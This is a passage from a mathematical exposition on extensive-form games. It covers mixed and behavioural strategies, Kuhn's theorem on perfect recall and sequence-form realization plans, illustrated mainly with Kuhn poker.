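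The effect of observations is clearer in the reduced plans. Once the pitcher's plan fixes his pitches, the history can vary only with the batter's two actions and the result. Replacing 16 by 2 in the formula gives 557 entries for his reduced plan. The batter's plan fixes his own actions but must allow for eight possible pitches each time, which gives 372,497 entries. The pitcher has 8^557 reduced plans, or about 10⁵⁰³, while the batter has 2^372,497, which has more than 112,000 digits. The pitcher has far fewer reduced plans, despite having four times as many actions at every decision, because he has fewer observations to prepare for.

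Poker provides more examples. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, give the number of information sets in three games. Leduc hold'em is a small research game with six cards and two betting rounds. Heads-up limit hold'em is Texas hold'em for two players with fixed bet sizes, and people play it competitively. The table below adds the baseball model and counts the cells of the normal form, which is the product of the two players' numbers of pure plans:

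| Game | Information sets, both players | Cells in the normal form |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | 4,096 |
| Leduc hold'em | 288 | more than 10⁸⁶ |
| Baseball model | 22,341,698 | a number with about 13.5 million digits |
| Heads-up limit hold'em | 3.19 × 10¹⁴ | a number with at least 96 trillion digits |

The last figure is a lower bound that assumes only two actions at each information set. Treating hands that differ only by an exchange of suits as equivalent reduces the number of information sets to 1.38 × 10¹³, but the number of cells would still have more than four trillion digits. Even Leduc hold'em is far too large for any method that writes out the table. Bowling and colleagues nevertheless solved heads-up limit hold'em almost exactly, using an algorithm that stores numbers for each information set rather than for each plan.

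### Many plans do not make a game hard

If both players in Kuhn poker show their cards, each has twelve information sets instead of six, and 4,096 pure plans instead of 64. But the game becomes much easier to solve, because it now has perfect information. Backward induction solves it in one pass through the 55 nodes, without comparing whole plans.

The baseball model is another such case. Ferrando and Kohn assume that the result of a pitch depends on the current pitch and the batter's action, but not on earlier pitches. They prove that all histories with the same count of balls and strikes then have the same value for the rest of the contest. One can therefore work backwards from three balls and two strikes, where the next pitch must end the contest. This takes twelve tables, each with eight rows and two columns, instead of one table whose size has millions of digits. The shortcut fails if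 the pitcher tires or the batter learns from earlier pitches, unless the model tracks these changes along with the count. The number of pure plans is the same whether or not the shortcut works, since it depends only on the information sets and the actions.

Players have fewer plans when they have less information. If player 2 in Kuhn poker may not look at her card, she has two information sets and only four plans. If player 1 forgets his card after checking, his three information sets for facing a bet merge into one, leaving him with four information sets and 2⁴ = 16 pure plans instead of 64. The recursion for reduced plans does not apply without perfect recall, but one can count them directly. Player 1 can choose his first moves for the three cards in eight ways. If he bets with all three, he has no later decision to plan. Each of the other seven ways leaves him two choices for facing a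 bet, so he has 1 + 7 × 2 = 15 reduced plans.

Some forgetting is harmless. In Jotto, the guesser loses nothing by forgetting the order of her guesses, as long as she remembers which words are still possible. Forgetting his card would hurt Player 1 in Kuhn poker, since he would like to call with the King and fold with the Jack. Imperfect recall can make good strategies much harder to compute, even though it leaves fewer plans to choose from.

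## Randomising over plans and randomising at each decision

Player 1 in Kuhn poker can randomise once, over whole plans before the deal, or separately at each information set he reaches.

A normal-form strategy, which most authors call a mixed strategy, is a probability distribution over player i's set of pure plans Sᵢ, where σᵢ(s) is the probability of plan s. A behavioural strategy has a separate probability distribution over the actions A(I) at each information set I, where βᵢ(a | I) is the probability of action a. The draws at different information sets are independent. A pure plan is a special case of both, with all the probability on one plan or on one action at each information set.

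In their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, Luce and Raiffa compared a pure plan to a book of instructions with one page for each information set. A normal-form strategy is a random draw from a library of such books, while a behavioural strategy is a single book in which every page describes a lottery.

The two need very different amounts of data. Player 1 in Kuhn poker has 64 pure plans, so a normal-form strategy takes 63 numbers (the last weight follows from the others). Using only his 27 reduced plans brings this down to 26. A behavioural strategy takes six numbers, one for each information set, because the probability of one action fixes the probability of the other. In general, the comparison is between

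|Sᵢ| − 1 and Σ (|A(I)| − 1), summed over every I in ℐᵢ.

With a 52-card deck, these formulas give about 2 × 10³¹ numbers for a normal-form strategy and 104 for a behavioural one. In *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form*, Ponssard (1974) points out another drawback of the normal form, which is that a game with a single optimal behavioural strategy can have many optimal normal-form strategies. Someone solving the table discovers this only after a long calculation.

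### What the probabilities stand for

Read most literally, a normal-form strategy is a private lottery over plans. Before each hand, player 1 draws a slip of paper with a plan on it, shows it to nobody and follows the plan. He has little reason to do this, because in an equilibrium every plan he might draw has the same expected payoff against the other player's strategy. The lottery protects him only against an opponent who would notice and exploit a fixed plan.

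In another reading, nobody randomises. Player 2 faces someone from a large population in which each person follows one fixed plan, and a plan's weight is the share of people who follow it. σ₁ can also describe player 2's beliefs about which plan player 1 will follow, even if player 1 settled on one long ago. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, prefer the interpretation as beliefs and treat both kinds of strategy as conjectures about how a player would play.

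Thompson (1952), in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, a RAND Corporation working paper, gives two reasons for studying behavioural strategies. One is his suggestion that a "player" may really be a team whose members can neither agree on a common plan between plays nor communicate adequately during one, so each member has to randomise alone. The other, which he thought more important, is that several games had proved much easier to solve with them.

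The mathematics is the same under all these readings, but they differ in what they require of the players. Someone has to carry out a lottery, whereas a population only needs members who differ, and a belief only needs an opponent who is unsure.

### Converting one into the other

To turn a behavioural strategy into a normal-form strategy, multiply the probabilities of all the actions that a plan names:

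σᵢ(s) = ∏ βᵢ(s(I) | I), with one factor for every I in ℐᵢ.

This amounts to making every random choice in advance, including those for information sets that play may never reach, and writing the results down as a plan. The weights add up to 1 because the plans cover every combination of actions.

The opposite conversion uses division. Say that a plan allows an information set if none of the player's own earlier actions in the plan rules it out. Let Sᵢ(I) be the set of plans that allow I, and Sᵢ(I, a) the set of those that also choose a there. Then

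βᵢ(a | I) = σᵢ(Sᵢ(I, a)) / σᵢ(Sᵢ(I)),

where σᵢ of a set means the total weight of the plans in it. This is a conditional probability: how likely the player is to choose a, given that his own plan has not kept him away from I.

Averaging over all the plans instead can give the wrong probabilities. Suppose that player 1 tosses a coin between two plans that differ only for the King. The first bets with the King, so its entry for facing a bet after checking, which is "fold", is never used. The second checks and then calls. Averaging the entries would make him fold the King half the time when he faces a bet after checking, although neither plan ever checks a King and then folds it. The division leaves out the first plan, which does not allow the information set where he faces that bet, and gives calling a probability of 1.

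If no plan with positive weight allows I, the divisor is zero and the formula is undefined. Any distribution over A(I) can then be used without affecting play, because the player's own choices keep him from ever reaching I. Sakos and Foo and Schipper give every action the same probability in this case. The New York University lecture slides *Games in Extensive Form* instead give each action the total weight of all the plans that name it at I, which can produce a quite different distribution.

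### One strategy, two lotteries

Suppose player 1 uses the following behavioural strategy, which is one of his optimal strategies. With the Jack, he bets with probability 1/3 and otherwise checks, then folds if player 2 bets. With the Queen, he always checks, and calls a bet with probability 2/3. With the King, he always bets.

The product rule spreads it over four reduced plans. For example, betting with the Jack and calling with the Queen has weight 1/3 × 2/3 = 2/9. But a lottery over just two plans gives the same play:

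| Jack | Queen | King | Weight by the product rule | Weight with two plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet | check, call | bet | 2/9 | 0 |
| bet | check, fold | bet | 1/9 | 1/3 |
| check, fold | check, call | bet | 4/9 | 2/3 |
| check, fold | check, fold | bet | 2/9 | 0 |

In both columns, the plans that bet with the Jack have a total weight of 1/3, and those that call with the Queen have 2/3. The division formula therefore recovers the behavioural strategy above from both lotteries. At the information set where player 1 has checked a Jack and faces a bet, the divisor is 2/3, the weight of the plans that check the Jack. All of these plans fold, so the probability of folding is 1. The divisor is zero at the information set where he has checked a King and faces a bet, because every plan bets with the King at his first move.

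The lotteries themselves are different. With the two plans, player 1's bluffs and calls are perfectly correlated because he folds the Queen exactly when he would have bluffed with the Jack. With the product rule, they are independent. Player 2 cannot detect the difference because player 1 holds only one card in a hand, so no hand shows both what he does with the Jack and what he does with the Queen.

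His expected payoff does not depend on the correlation either. In the earlier example, player 2's plan was to bet with the Jack or the King after a check, and to call a bet only with the King. Against that plan, player 1's four plans earn 1/6, −1/6, 0 and −1/3 of a dollar per hand, in the order of the table. With either set of weights, the average is −1/18, the value of the game.

Infinitely many other lotteries have the same effect. For any t from 0 to 1/3, the first and last plans can each have weight t, the second 1/3 − t and the third 2/3 − t. The two-plan lottery has t = 0 and the product rule has t = 2/9. In general, how few plans are enough depends on the number of action sequences rather than the total number of plans.

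The correlation would matter if player 1 drew one plan and kept it for a whole evening, because player 2 might see him bluff with a Jack and conclude that he will fold his Queens. But a whole evening is a longer game with more information sets, and a behavioural strategy for that game can produce the same correlation, provided player 1 remembers the earlier hands. He would randomise in the first hand and let his later choices depend on what he had done before. For example, if he had bluffed with a Jack, he would fold every Queen from then on.

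### Kuhn's theorem

Two strategies of a player are realization-equivalent if they give every ending of the game the same probability, whatever the other players do. Checking this against the others' pure plans is enough, because every other case is an average of these. Thompson defines two strategies as equivalent if they give the same expected payoffs against all opposing strategies and for every way of assigning payoffs to the endings. For strategies of the same kind, the two definitions agree. If two strategies gave some ending different probabilities, assigning a payoff of 1 to that ending and 0 to all the others would make their expected payoffs differ.

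Kuhn's theorem, from the 1953 paper in which he introduced perfect recall, applies to finite games:

*If a player has perfect recall, every normal-form strategy of that player has a realization-equivalent behavioural strategy, and every behavioural strategy has a realization-equivalent normal-form strategy.*

Only the player's own memory matters. The opponents may forget whatever they like.

The proof below follows the usual textbook argument, which *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem* (Foo and Schipper) takes from Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013). Fix the others' pure plans and an ending z. The players and chance make their random choices independently, so the probability of z is a product of two factors. One depends on the others' plans and on chance, and is the same for any strategy of player i. The other is the probability that player i chooses every action of his own on the path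 to z. For a normal-form strategy, this probability is the total weight of the plans that allow z, and for a behavioural strategy, it is the product of the probabilities of his actions along the path. We need to show that this total and this product are equal.

To convert a normal-form strategy into a behavioural strategy βᵢ, we define βᵢ by the division formula. The proof first checks that this formula makes sense, using perfect recall. An information set may contain several positions, and the formula treats them all alike. With perfect recall, the player has the same record at all of them, so a plan that allows one of these positions allows them all. Without perfect recall, different plans might lead to different positions in the same set. Those positions could then require different action probabilities, but a behavioural strategy has only one distribution for the whole set.

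The resulting numbers are probabilities because every plan that allows I chooses exactly one action there, so the numerators for all the actions add up to the denominator.

Now suppose that the path to z passes through player i's information sets I₁, I₂, …, I_L, where he chooses a₁, a₂, …, a_L. A plan allows I₂ exactly when it allows I₁ and chooses a₁ there, and the same holds at each later step. The numerator of each fraction is therefore the divisor of the next one. If none of the divisors is zero, everything cancels except the last numerator and the first divisor:

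∏ βᵢ(aₖ | Iₖ) = (weight of the plans that allow z) / (weight of the plans that allow I₁).

Player i makes no move before I₁, so every plan allows I₁ and the divisor is 1. This leaves the weight of the plans that allow z, as required. For example, the probability that player 1 does his part in "check with the Jack, then fold" is (2/3)/1 × (2/3)/(2/3) = 2/3.

If a divisor on the path to z is zero, the weight of the plans that allow z is also zero. The weight starts at 1, and at the step where it first falls to zero, the numerator is zero while the divisor is still positive. The behavioural strategy gives the action at that step probability zero, so the whole product is zero whatever distributions the player uses later. The rule for a zero divisor therefore does not affect the product.

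**From a behavioural to a normal-form strategy.** Suppose σᵢ is defined by the product rule, and consider the total weight of the plans that allow z. These plans agree at I₁, …, I_L and include every combination of actions at the other information sets. The total therefore factors into the product of the action probabilities on the path and, for each other information set, the sum of the probabilities of all actions there. Each of those sums is 1, so the total equals the product along the path.

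This half of the proof requires only that no path passes through the same information set twice, which is a weaker condition than perfect recall. If a path did, a plan would have to repeat its action there, while a behavioural strategy could choose a different one each time. Thompson credits this half to Norman Dalkey and the other to Kuhn.

Sakos instead proves the first half by induction on the length of the player's own action sequences. If the two strategies give a sequence the same probability, multiplying by the conditional probability of the next action shows that they also give the longer sequence the same probability. Cancelling the fractions gives the same result in one step.

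The theorem also implies that every finite game with perfect recall has an equilibrium in behavioural strategies. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in normal-form strategies. With perfect recall, each player can replace their equilibrium strategy with an equivalent behavioural one without changing anyone's payoff. The new strategies also form an equilibrium, because a player who could gain by switching to another behavioural strategy could also have gained in the original equilibrium by switching to the corresponding normal-form strategy. Without perfect recall, an equilibrium in behavioural strategies may not exist.

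### Perfect recall is also necessary

The converse of the theorem also holds. If every information set offers at least two actions, and every normal-form strategy of a player has an equivalent behavioural strategy, then the player has perfect recall. Thompson proved this in his 1952 paper, while Foo and Schipper credit Kuhn with both directions. Most textbooks prove only that perfect recall is sufficient.

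To see why the converse holds, suppose that the player does not have perfect recall. Some information set I then contains two positions, h and h′, with different records. Say the record at h includes an action a that is missing from the record at h′. The player tosses a coin between two plans. The first leads to h and takes some action c at I. The second leads to h′, rules out h by departing from a, and takes a different action d at I. Under this mixture, the player can reach h but never chooses d there, whereas at h′ he chooses d with positive probability. A behavioural strategy has only one probability for d at I, so it cannot reproduce both.

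In effect, the plan the player drew gives him information he has forgotten. The dissertation *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* formalises this idea: without perfect recall, strategies can contain information beyond what the information sets describe, and normal-form strategies can contain a kind of information that behavioural strategies cannot.

The condition about two actions excludes a trivial exception. If a player has only one action available somewhere, forgetting that he took it may make no difference, because every plan includes it.

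Thompson also asked a less demanding question, whether behavioural strategies can guarantee as much as normal-form strategies do for every group of players, whatever the payoffs. Perfect recall is sufficient for this but not necessary. A player who has forgotten something may therefore still be able to guarantee the same payoffs with behavioural strategies, even if those strategies cannot reproduce every lottery over plans.

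### Infinite games

In the finite case, the proof adds up the weights of plans and divides one sum by another. Both steps can fail when a player has infinitely many information sets or actions. If a player tosses a fair coin at each of infinitely many information sets, the product rule gives every plan a weight of zero. If he picks a number between 0 and 1 at random and later has to act on it, each information set "I picked x" has probability zero, so the division formula gives 0/0.

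Robert Aumann extended the theorem to infinite games in *Mixed and behavior strategies in infinite extensive games* (1964). He avoided putting a probability distribution on the enormous set of all plans by having the player draw a point from an ordinary probability space, such as a random number between 0 and 1. The result determines the player's plan. Conditional distributions, which are defined even when single outcomes have probability zero, replace the fractions.

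Plans that have no well-defined expected payoff must also be excluded. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022) give a bargaining example in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*. One player offers a share x between 0 and 1, and the other accepts or rejects it. The second player could plan to accept exactly the offers in some set A. If A is so irregular that it has no well-defined length, a randomly chosen offer has no well-defined probability of being accepted, so the plan has no expected payoff. This restriction applies to the plans themselves and is unrelated to the players' memory.

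Heymann and colleagues also show that the theorem does not require a game tree. They describe each decision by the events the decision maker can observe beforehand, without fixing an order of moves at the outset. They prove for continuous action sets that perfect recall implies the equivalence, and they prove the converse.

### What equivalent strategies leave open

Equivalent strategies can prescribe different actions after a mistake. In the example above, player 1 always bets with the King, so his behavioural strategy may specify either calling or folding after he checks it. Every ending has the same probability either way, but if he checks a King by accident and player 2 bets, calling wins $2 and folding loses $1. Thompson proved that two equivalent behavioural strategies can differ only at information sets that the player's own earlier choices make unreachable. Equivalent normal-form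 strategies can also differ in how they correlate the player's choices, as the two lotteries do.

If an information set is unreached because of the opponent's choices, equivalent strategies must still agree there, since equivalence must hold against every strategy of the opponent. But optimality may not determine what the player does there.

*Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974) shows how this happens in a small poker game. Player 1 gets a high or a low card with equal probability. He can drop, which gives both players 0, or raise by one or two units. Player 2 does not see the card. If she drops after a raise, she pays him 1. If she calls a small raise, she pays 2 against a high card and wins 1 against a low one. If she calls a large raise, she pays 3 against a high card and wins 2 against a low one.

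Player 1's optimal strategy is to make the large raise with every high card and with two thirds of his low cards, and to drop the rest. Player 2 responds to a large raise by dropping with probability 2/3 and calling with probability 1/3. Player 1 never makes the small raise, which Player 2 can deter by dropping in response with any probability from 1/3 to 1/2. He would gain by making the small raise with a high card if she dropped less often, or by bluffing with a low card if she dropped more often.

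Suppose he makes the small raise anyway. Player 2 now knows he has made a mistake, but not which card he holds. Randomising is a best response for her only if she thinks the probability of a high card is exactly 2/3, and his optimal strategy gives her no reason to think so. Ponssard concludes that her mixture makes sense only as a threat, meant to deter a move he has already made.

His other paper keeps these payoffs but makes the low card twice as likely. He finds four extreme optimal normal-form strategies for player 2, from which all her other optimal ones can be mixed. Converting them leaves only two behavioural strategies, which drop after a small raise with probability 1/3 and 1/2. The conversion thus removes the duplicates that come from correlation, but it does not tell her what to do about the mistake. Ponssard tries three assumptions, each of which has player 1 make the mistake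 occasionally. They differ in which quantity must be at least some tiny number ε:

| What must be at least ε | Player 2 drops after a small raise with probability |
|---|---|
| the probability of the mistake with each card separately | 1/3 |
| the sum of its probabilities with a high card and with a low card | 7/15 |
| the probability that play reaches player 2's information set | 4/9 |

Unlike the second row, the third weights the probability for each card by how often player 1 is dealt that card. Under the third assumption, player 1 loses a ninth of a unit from the mistake with either card. Under the second, he loses 2/15 of a unit with a high card and 1/15 with a low one, so both cards contribute equally to his average loss over the deal. All three answers are optimal in the original game, so choosing among them requires a theory of mistakes.

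Kuhn poker has the same feature. Ponssard reports that Kuhn found twelve extreme optimal normal-form strategies for player 1, which reduce to a family of behavioural strategies with one free parameter. Player 1 can bluff with the Jack with any probability α from 0 to 1/3, as long as he bets with the King with probability 3α and calls with the Queen with probability α + 1/3. The running example has α = 1/3. All these strategies earn −1/18 against good play, but some exploit errors better than others. Ponssard's refinements have player 1 check some of his Kings, which may tempt a careless opponent into betting with the Queen.

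### Is an optimal strategy still worth following later?

Even on the expected path of play, the case for an optimal strategy can change once the game is under way. In a zero-sum game, a player can defend such a strategy on the grounds that no other has a better worst case. In *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, Aumann and Maschler (1972) describe the usual argument that follows: with perfect recall, an optimal normal-form strategy has an equivalent behavioural strategy, so it seems that the players would do well to follow that. They then give examples that they believe cast doubt on this conclusion.

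Ponssard restates their argument with his poker game. Before the deal, player 2's optimal strategy guarantees that she loses no more than 5/6 on average, whereas if she always drops after a raise, she can lose 1, because player 1 can raise with every card.

Now suppose that player 1 has made the large raise. If he follows his optimal strategy, the probability of a high card is 3/5, and she loses 1 on average whether she drops or calls. But if he raises only with high cards, her mixture loses 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3 = 5/3 on average, while dropping still loses 1. Her mixture is still a best response to his optimal strategy, but it no longer minimises her worst-case loss, since dropping for certain limits that loss to 1.

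This does not contradict Kuhn's theorem, which compares two strategies over the whole game. The mixture protects her against anything player 1 might do, including with low cards, whereas the calculation after the raise leaves out the hands in which he drops. The equivalence of the two strategies does not determine whether it is more reasonable for her to care about the guarantee from the start of the game or from her current information set.

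### Unknown probabilities

Kuhn's theorem is about random choices with known probabilities. *Kuhn's Theorem for Extensive Form Ellsberg Games* (2014) examines players who can also use random devices with unknown probabilities, such as an urn with an unknown mix of red and black balls, and who judge each strategy by its worst possible expected payoff. For these players, correlation between their random choices at different decisions can matter.

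Suppose player 1 draws a ball from such an urn before the deal. If it is red, he bets with the Jack and folds the Queen. If it is black, he checks and folds the Jack and calls with the Queen. He always bets with the King. Against the plan for player 2 used above, the first plan loses 1/6 of a dollar per hand and the second breaks even, so he loses at most 1/6 per hand whatever the mix of balls.

If he uses a separate urn for each card, the worst case is that one urn always makes him check and fold the Jack and the other always makes him fold the Queen, which costs him 1/3. With one urn, these could not happen together, because the colour that was bad for one card was good for the other. Randomising separately at each information set allows both to happen, so the worst case is worse.

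The paper proves that the two kinds of ambiguous strategy are equivalent only if the normal-form strategy is rectangular. Roughly, this means that the set of possible distributions already includes every combination of the possibilities at the separate information sets. The single urn does not meet this condition. The paper also finds that perfect recall is not enough to ensure that such players will want to carry out the plans they made in advance; the game must satisfy further restrictions.

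### Players who are unaware of some actions

A player may also be unaware that an action exists, which is different from not knowing whether someone took it. Foo and Schipper model this with several trees. The largest contains everything that can physically happen, and smaller ones leave out actions that some player is unaware of. A player at a position in the largest tree may have an information set in a smaller one, which represents the game as she then understands it. If she has never thought of some of the actions, she cannot randomise over a complete list of her own plans, which is one reason Foo and Schipper interpret normal-form strategies as conjectures.

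They prove that a player with perfect recall still has an equivalent behavioural strategy for every normal-form strategy, provided that she is not deluded about the past. In their example, player 1 can choose left, middle or right, but player 2 is unaware of "right". After "middle", player 2 chooses a or b, and if she chooses b, she then chooses between c and d. After "right", she faces the choice between c and d at once. Since she cannot imagine "right", she wrongly concludes that player 1 chose "middle" and that she has already chosen b.

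Suppose she tosses a coin between the plans "a and c" and "b and d". After "middle", she reaches the second choice only if she is following "b and d", so she always takes d there. After "right", she may be following either plan, so she takes c half the time. Both situations belong to the same information set, so no behavioural strategy can reproduce both frequencies. She has forgotten nothing and satisfies the formal condition for perfect recall, but she remembers a move that she never made. Foo and Schipper exclude such cases by requiring that a player's information set always contain a copy of her actual position.

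The converse of the theorem needs a much stronger assumption. Foo and Schipper prove the converse by assuming that a player's awareness stays constant along every path. Assuming only that awareness never decreases is not enough. For example, a player might be aware of only two of her four actions. If she took either of the other two, she would learn that both exist but not which one she had taken, so she does not have perfect recall. But she can never choose an action she is unaware of, so no strategy of either kind leads to the positions where she lacks this information, and the two kinds of strategy are still equivalent.

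## Realization plans: strategies described by sequences of moves

Behavioural strategies need few numbers, but they are awkward to optimise. Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker bets with the King with probability b, and calls with probability c if he has checked the King and faces a bet. He then checks and calls with probability (1 − b)c, a product of two of his own unknowns, which a linear program cannot contain. Longer chains of decisions give products with more factors.

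For example, suppose player 2 follows the earlier plan: she bets with the Jack or the King after a check, and calls a bet only with the King. Player 1's hands with the King then contribute (2b + 3(1 − b)c)/6 dollars to his expected payoff. Always betting, with an unused entry "fold" (b = 1, c = 0), contributes 1/3. Always checking and calling (b = 0, c = 1) contributes 1/2. The strategy halfway between them, b = c = 1/2, contributes 7/24, less than either. The same strategy is also halfway between checking and folding, which contributes 0, and always betting with an unused entry "call", which contributes 1/3. The average of those two payoffs is 1/6, which is less than 7/24. The payoff is therefore neither convex nor concave in the two probabilities. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, call this lack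 of convexity a major drawback of behavioural strategies.

Normal-form strategies avoid the problem because their expected payoff is a weighted average of the plans' payoffs, but they need an unknown for every plan. The sequence form has few unknowns and keeps the payoff linear by treating the product (1 − b)c as a single unknown, the probability of "check with the King, then call".

### Sequences and realization plans

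A sequence is the list of a player's own actions on the way to a point in the tree. In Kuhn poker, player 1 has 13 sequences. One is the empty sequence ∅, which applies before he has moved. The other twelve are "bet", "check", "check, fold" and "check, call" for each of the three cards.

With perfect recall, exactly one sequence of the player's own actions, σ_I, leads to each information set I. Adding an action a at I gives the sequence σ_I a. Every sequence except ∅ has this form, so its last action identifies it (treating "check" with the Jack and "check" with the Queen as different actions). A player therefore has 1 + Σ |A(I)| sequences, which is never more than the number of nodes in the tree (von Stengel, 1999, *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*).

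A realization plan is a vector x that gives, for each sequence σ, the probability x(σ) that the player plays all its actions. It counts only the player's own choices. If player 1 always bets with the King, x(K bet) is 1, although he gets the King in only a third of all hands. The entries must satisfy these conditions:

x(∅) = 1,

Σ x(σ_I a) = x(σ_I) for every I in ℐᵢ, summing over the actions a in A(I),

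x(σ) ≥ 0 for every sequence σ.

The middle line means that the probability of arriving at an information set, as far as it depends on the player, splits among the actions there. For player 1 in Kuhn poker, the equations are:

```
x(∅) = 1

x(J bet) + x(J check) = x(∅)
x(Q bet) + x(Q check) = x(∅)
x(K bet) + x(K check) = x(∅)

x(J check, fold) + x(J check, call) = x(J check)
x(Q check, fold) + x(Q check, call) = x(Q check)
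x(K check, fold) + x(K check, call) = x(K check)
```

These seven equations in 13 unknowns leave six numbers free, the same number required to specify a behavioural strategy. Player 2 also has 13 sequences and seven equations, but all six of her information sets follow the empty sequence, so each of her equations after the first requires two entries to add up to 1.

Any behavioural strategy produces a vector that satisfies the conditions, since the probabilities at each information set add up to 1. Conversely, a vector that satisfies them determines a behavioural strategy by division:

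βᵢ(a | I) = x(σ_I a) / x(σ_I).

In an example from Farina and colleagues, a sequence has probability 0.5 and its two continuations at an information set have probabilities 0.1 and 0.4. The player therefore chooses the first action there with probability 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the second with probability 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Multiplying such fractions along a sequence σ gives x(σ), as in the proof of Kuhn's theorem, so the resulting behavioural strategy has the original realization plan. If x(σ_I) = 0, where σ_I is the player's sequence leading to information set I, the player can choose among the actions at I with any probabilities.

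A normal-form strategy also has a realization plan, in which x(σ) is the total weight of the pure plans that choose every action in σ. Two normal-form strategies are realization-equivalent exactly when their realization plans are the same. Both lotteries for player 1 in the previous section therefore give the same 13 numbers. The lotteries differ in the correlation between his bluffs and his calls, but a realization plan does not include this correlation.

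Averaging two realization plans entry by entry has the same effect as tossing a fair coin to choose between them. In the example with the King, this gives "bet", "check" and "check, call" a probability of 1/2 each, and "check, fold" a probability of 0. The contribution to the expected payoff is then 5/12, halfway between 1/3 and 1/2.

### The payoff matrix

The sequence form replaces the normal form's table with a matrix A that has a row for each of player 1's sequences and a column for each of player 2's. If a pair of sequences leads to an ending, its entry is player 1's payoff there times the probability of the chance moves on the way. If the pair leads to several endings, because chance can go different ways, the entry is their sum. All other entries are zero. If player 2 uses the realization plan y, player 1's expected payoff is

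Σ x(σ) A(σ, τ) y(τ), summed over all pairs of sequences σ and τ.

Each term contains one unknown from each player, so the payoff is linear in x when y is fixed and linear in y when x is fixed.

In Kuhn poker, every entry includes the factor 1/6 for the deal. This part of the matrix covers the deal in which player 1 has the Queen and player 2 the King, with blank cells for zeros:

| Player 1, Queen | After check: check | After check: bet | After bet: fold | After bet: call |
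|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet | | | 1/6 | −2/6 |
| check | −1/6 | | | |
| check, fold | | −1/6 | | |
| check, call | | −2/6 | | |

The other five deals give blocks of the same shape. The whole matrix has 13 × 13 = 169 cells, 30 of them nonzero, one for each ending of the game. The normal form has 4,096 cells, and the reduced normal form has 1,728. With a 52-card deck, each player has 209 sequences, and 13,260 of the 43,681 cells are nonzero. The normal form for that deck would need about 2 × 10³¹ rows and as many columns.

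Once player 2's strategy is fixed, each of player 1's sequences has a single number that measures what it contributes. The next table uses her plan from above and player 1's optimal strategy from the previous section (bet with the Jack with probability 1/3, always check the Queen and call with probability 2/3, always bet with the King). Each cell gives the probability of the sequence times its payoff, in sixths of a dollar:

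| Sequence | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| bet | 1/3 × (−1) | 0 × (−1) | 1 × 2 |
| check | 2/3 × (−1) | 1 × 0 | 0 × 1 |
| check, fold | 2/3 × (−1) | 1/3 × (−2) | 0 × (−1) |
| check, call | 0 × (−2) | 2/3 × 0 | 0 × 2 |

The "check" row covers only hands in which both players check. The twelve products add up to −1/3. Multiplying this by 1/6 gives −1/18, so player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a dollar per hand. The calculation with whole plans gave the same result.

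The sequence form can be larger than the reduced normal form. In one of von Stengel's examples, it has five rows and three columns, while the reduced normal form has three rows and two columns. The sequence form's size advantage comes with parallel information sets, which multiply the number of plans but only add to the number of sequences. In the example from Savani and von Stengel in which player 2 has twelve reduced plans, a distribution over those plans needs eleven independent probabilities, while the sequence form needs only four.

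### Few constraints, exponentially many corners

A player's realization plans form a polytope, a flat-sided body like a cube or a pyramid but usually in more than three dimensions. A polytope can have far more corners than sides. For example, a cube in m dimensions has 2m sides and 2ᵐ corners.

Player 2's realization plans in Kuhn poker form a six-dimensional cube, because she has one free probability between 0 and 1 at each of her six information sets. The cube has twelve sides and 64 corners. For player 1, the probabilities of "bet", "check, fold" and "check, call" add up to 1 for each card, so the possibilities for one card form a triangle. Combining the three triangles gives a six-dimensional body with nine sides and 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 corners. For each player, the number of corners equals the number of reduced plans.

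By comparison, each player's normal-form strategies form a 63-dimensional body with 64 corners and 64 sides. Mapping each strategy to its realization plan projects this body onto the smaller body of realization plans. In general, the projection reduces the number of dimensions and sides from exponential to linear in the size of the tree, but leaves one corner for each reduced plan.

The correspondence between corners and reduced plans holds in every game with perfect recall. A reduced plan corresponds to the realization plan with entry 1 for every sequence whose actions it chooses and 0 for all others. This vector must be a corner, because if it were halfway between two different realization plans, one of them would have an entry below 0 or above 1.

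There are no other corners because every realization plan is an average of reduced plans. The player can draw an action at each of their first information sets, using the probabilities from the division formula, then do the same at every information set that could come next, until no further decision can follow. This produces a random reduced plan, and the average of these random plans is the original realization plan. A realization plan with any entry strictly between 0 and 1 is therefore an average of several different reduced plans and cannot be a corner.

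*Tropical Gaussian Anticoncentration* (2026) proves the same fact by working backwards from the ends of the game. At a decision, a realization plan is a weighted average of the available actions, each combined with a way of continuing. When the player observes something, the plan must cover every possible observation, so one can draw a continuation for each independently. *Block-Coordinate Methods and Restarting for Solving Extensive-Form Games* (2023) uses these two operations, averaging at decisions and combining at observations, to define a class of such bodies, called treeplexes.

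*Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games* (2022) gives an upper bound of Aᵏ on the number of corners, where A is the largest number of actions at any information set and k is the largest possible sum of the entries of a realization plan, which equals the largest number of ones in any corner. In Kuhn poker, k is 7 for both players, counting the entry for ∅, so the bound is 2⁷ = 128. The actual number of corners is 27 for the first player and 64 for the second.

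A short description of the allowed probabilities can be useful even at a single information set. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) restricts the probabilities at an information set with m actions to a polytope with m! corners. Each corner corresponds to a ranking of the actions in which each action is ε times as likely as the one before, for some small ε. The paper describes this polytope with m² additional variables instead of listing its corners.

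### Breaking a realization plan into a few pure plans

A player can use a realization plan directly by calculating the move probabilities at each information set when the player reaches it. Other uses require a lottery over complete plans, such as when a mediator recommends a plan to each player before the game. The product rule gives such a lottery, but it may assign positive probability to every reduced plan. With 52 cards, that could mean 3⁵² plans for player 1.

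Far fewer are enough. By a theorem of Carathéodory, every point in a body with d dimensions is a weighted average of at most d + 1 of its corners. The dimension of a player's set of realization plans is the sum of |A(I)| − 1 over the information sets. That makes at most

1 + Σ (|A(I)| − 1)

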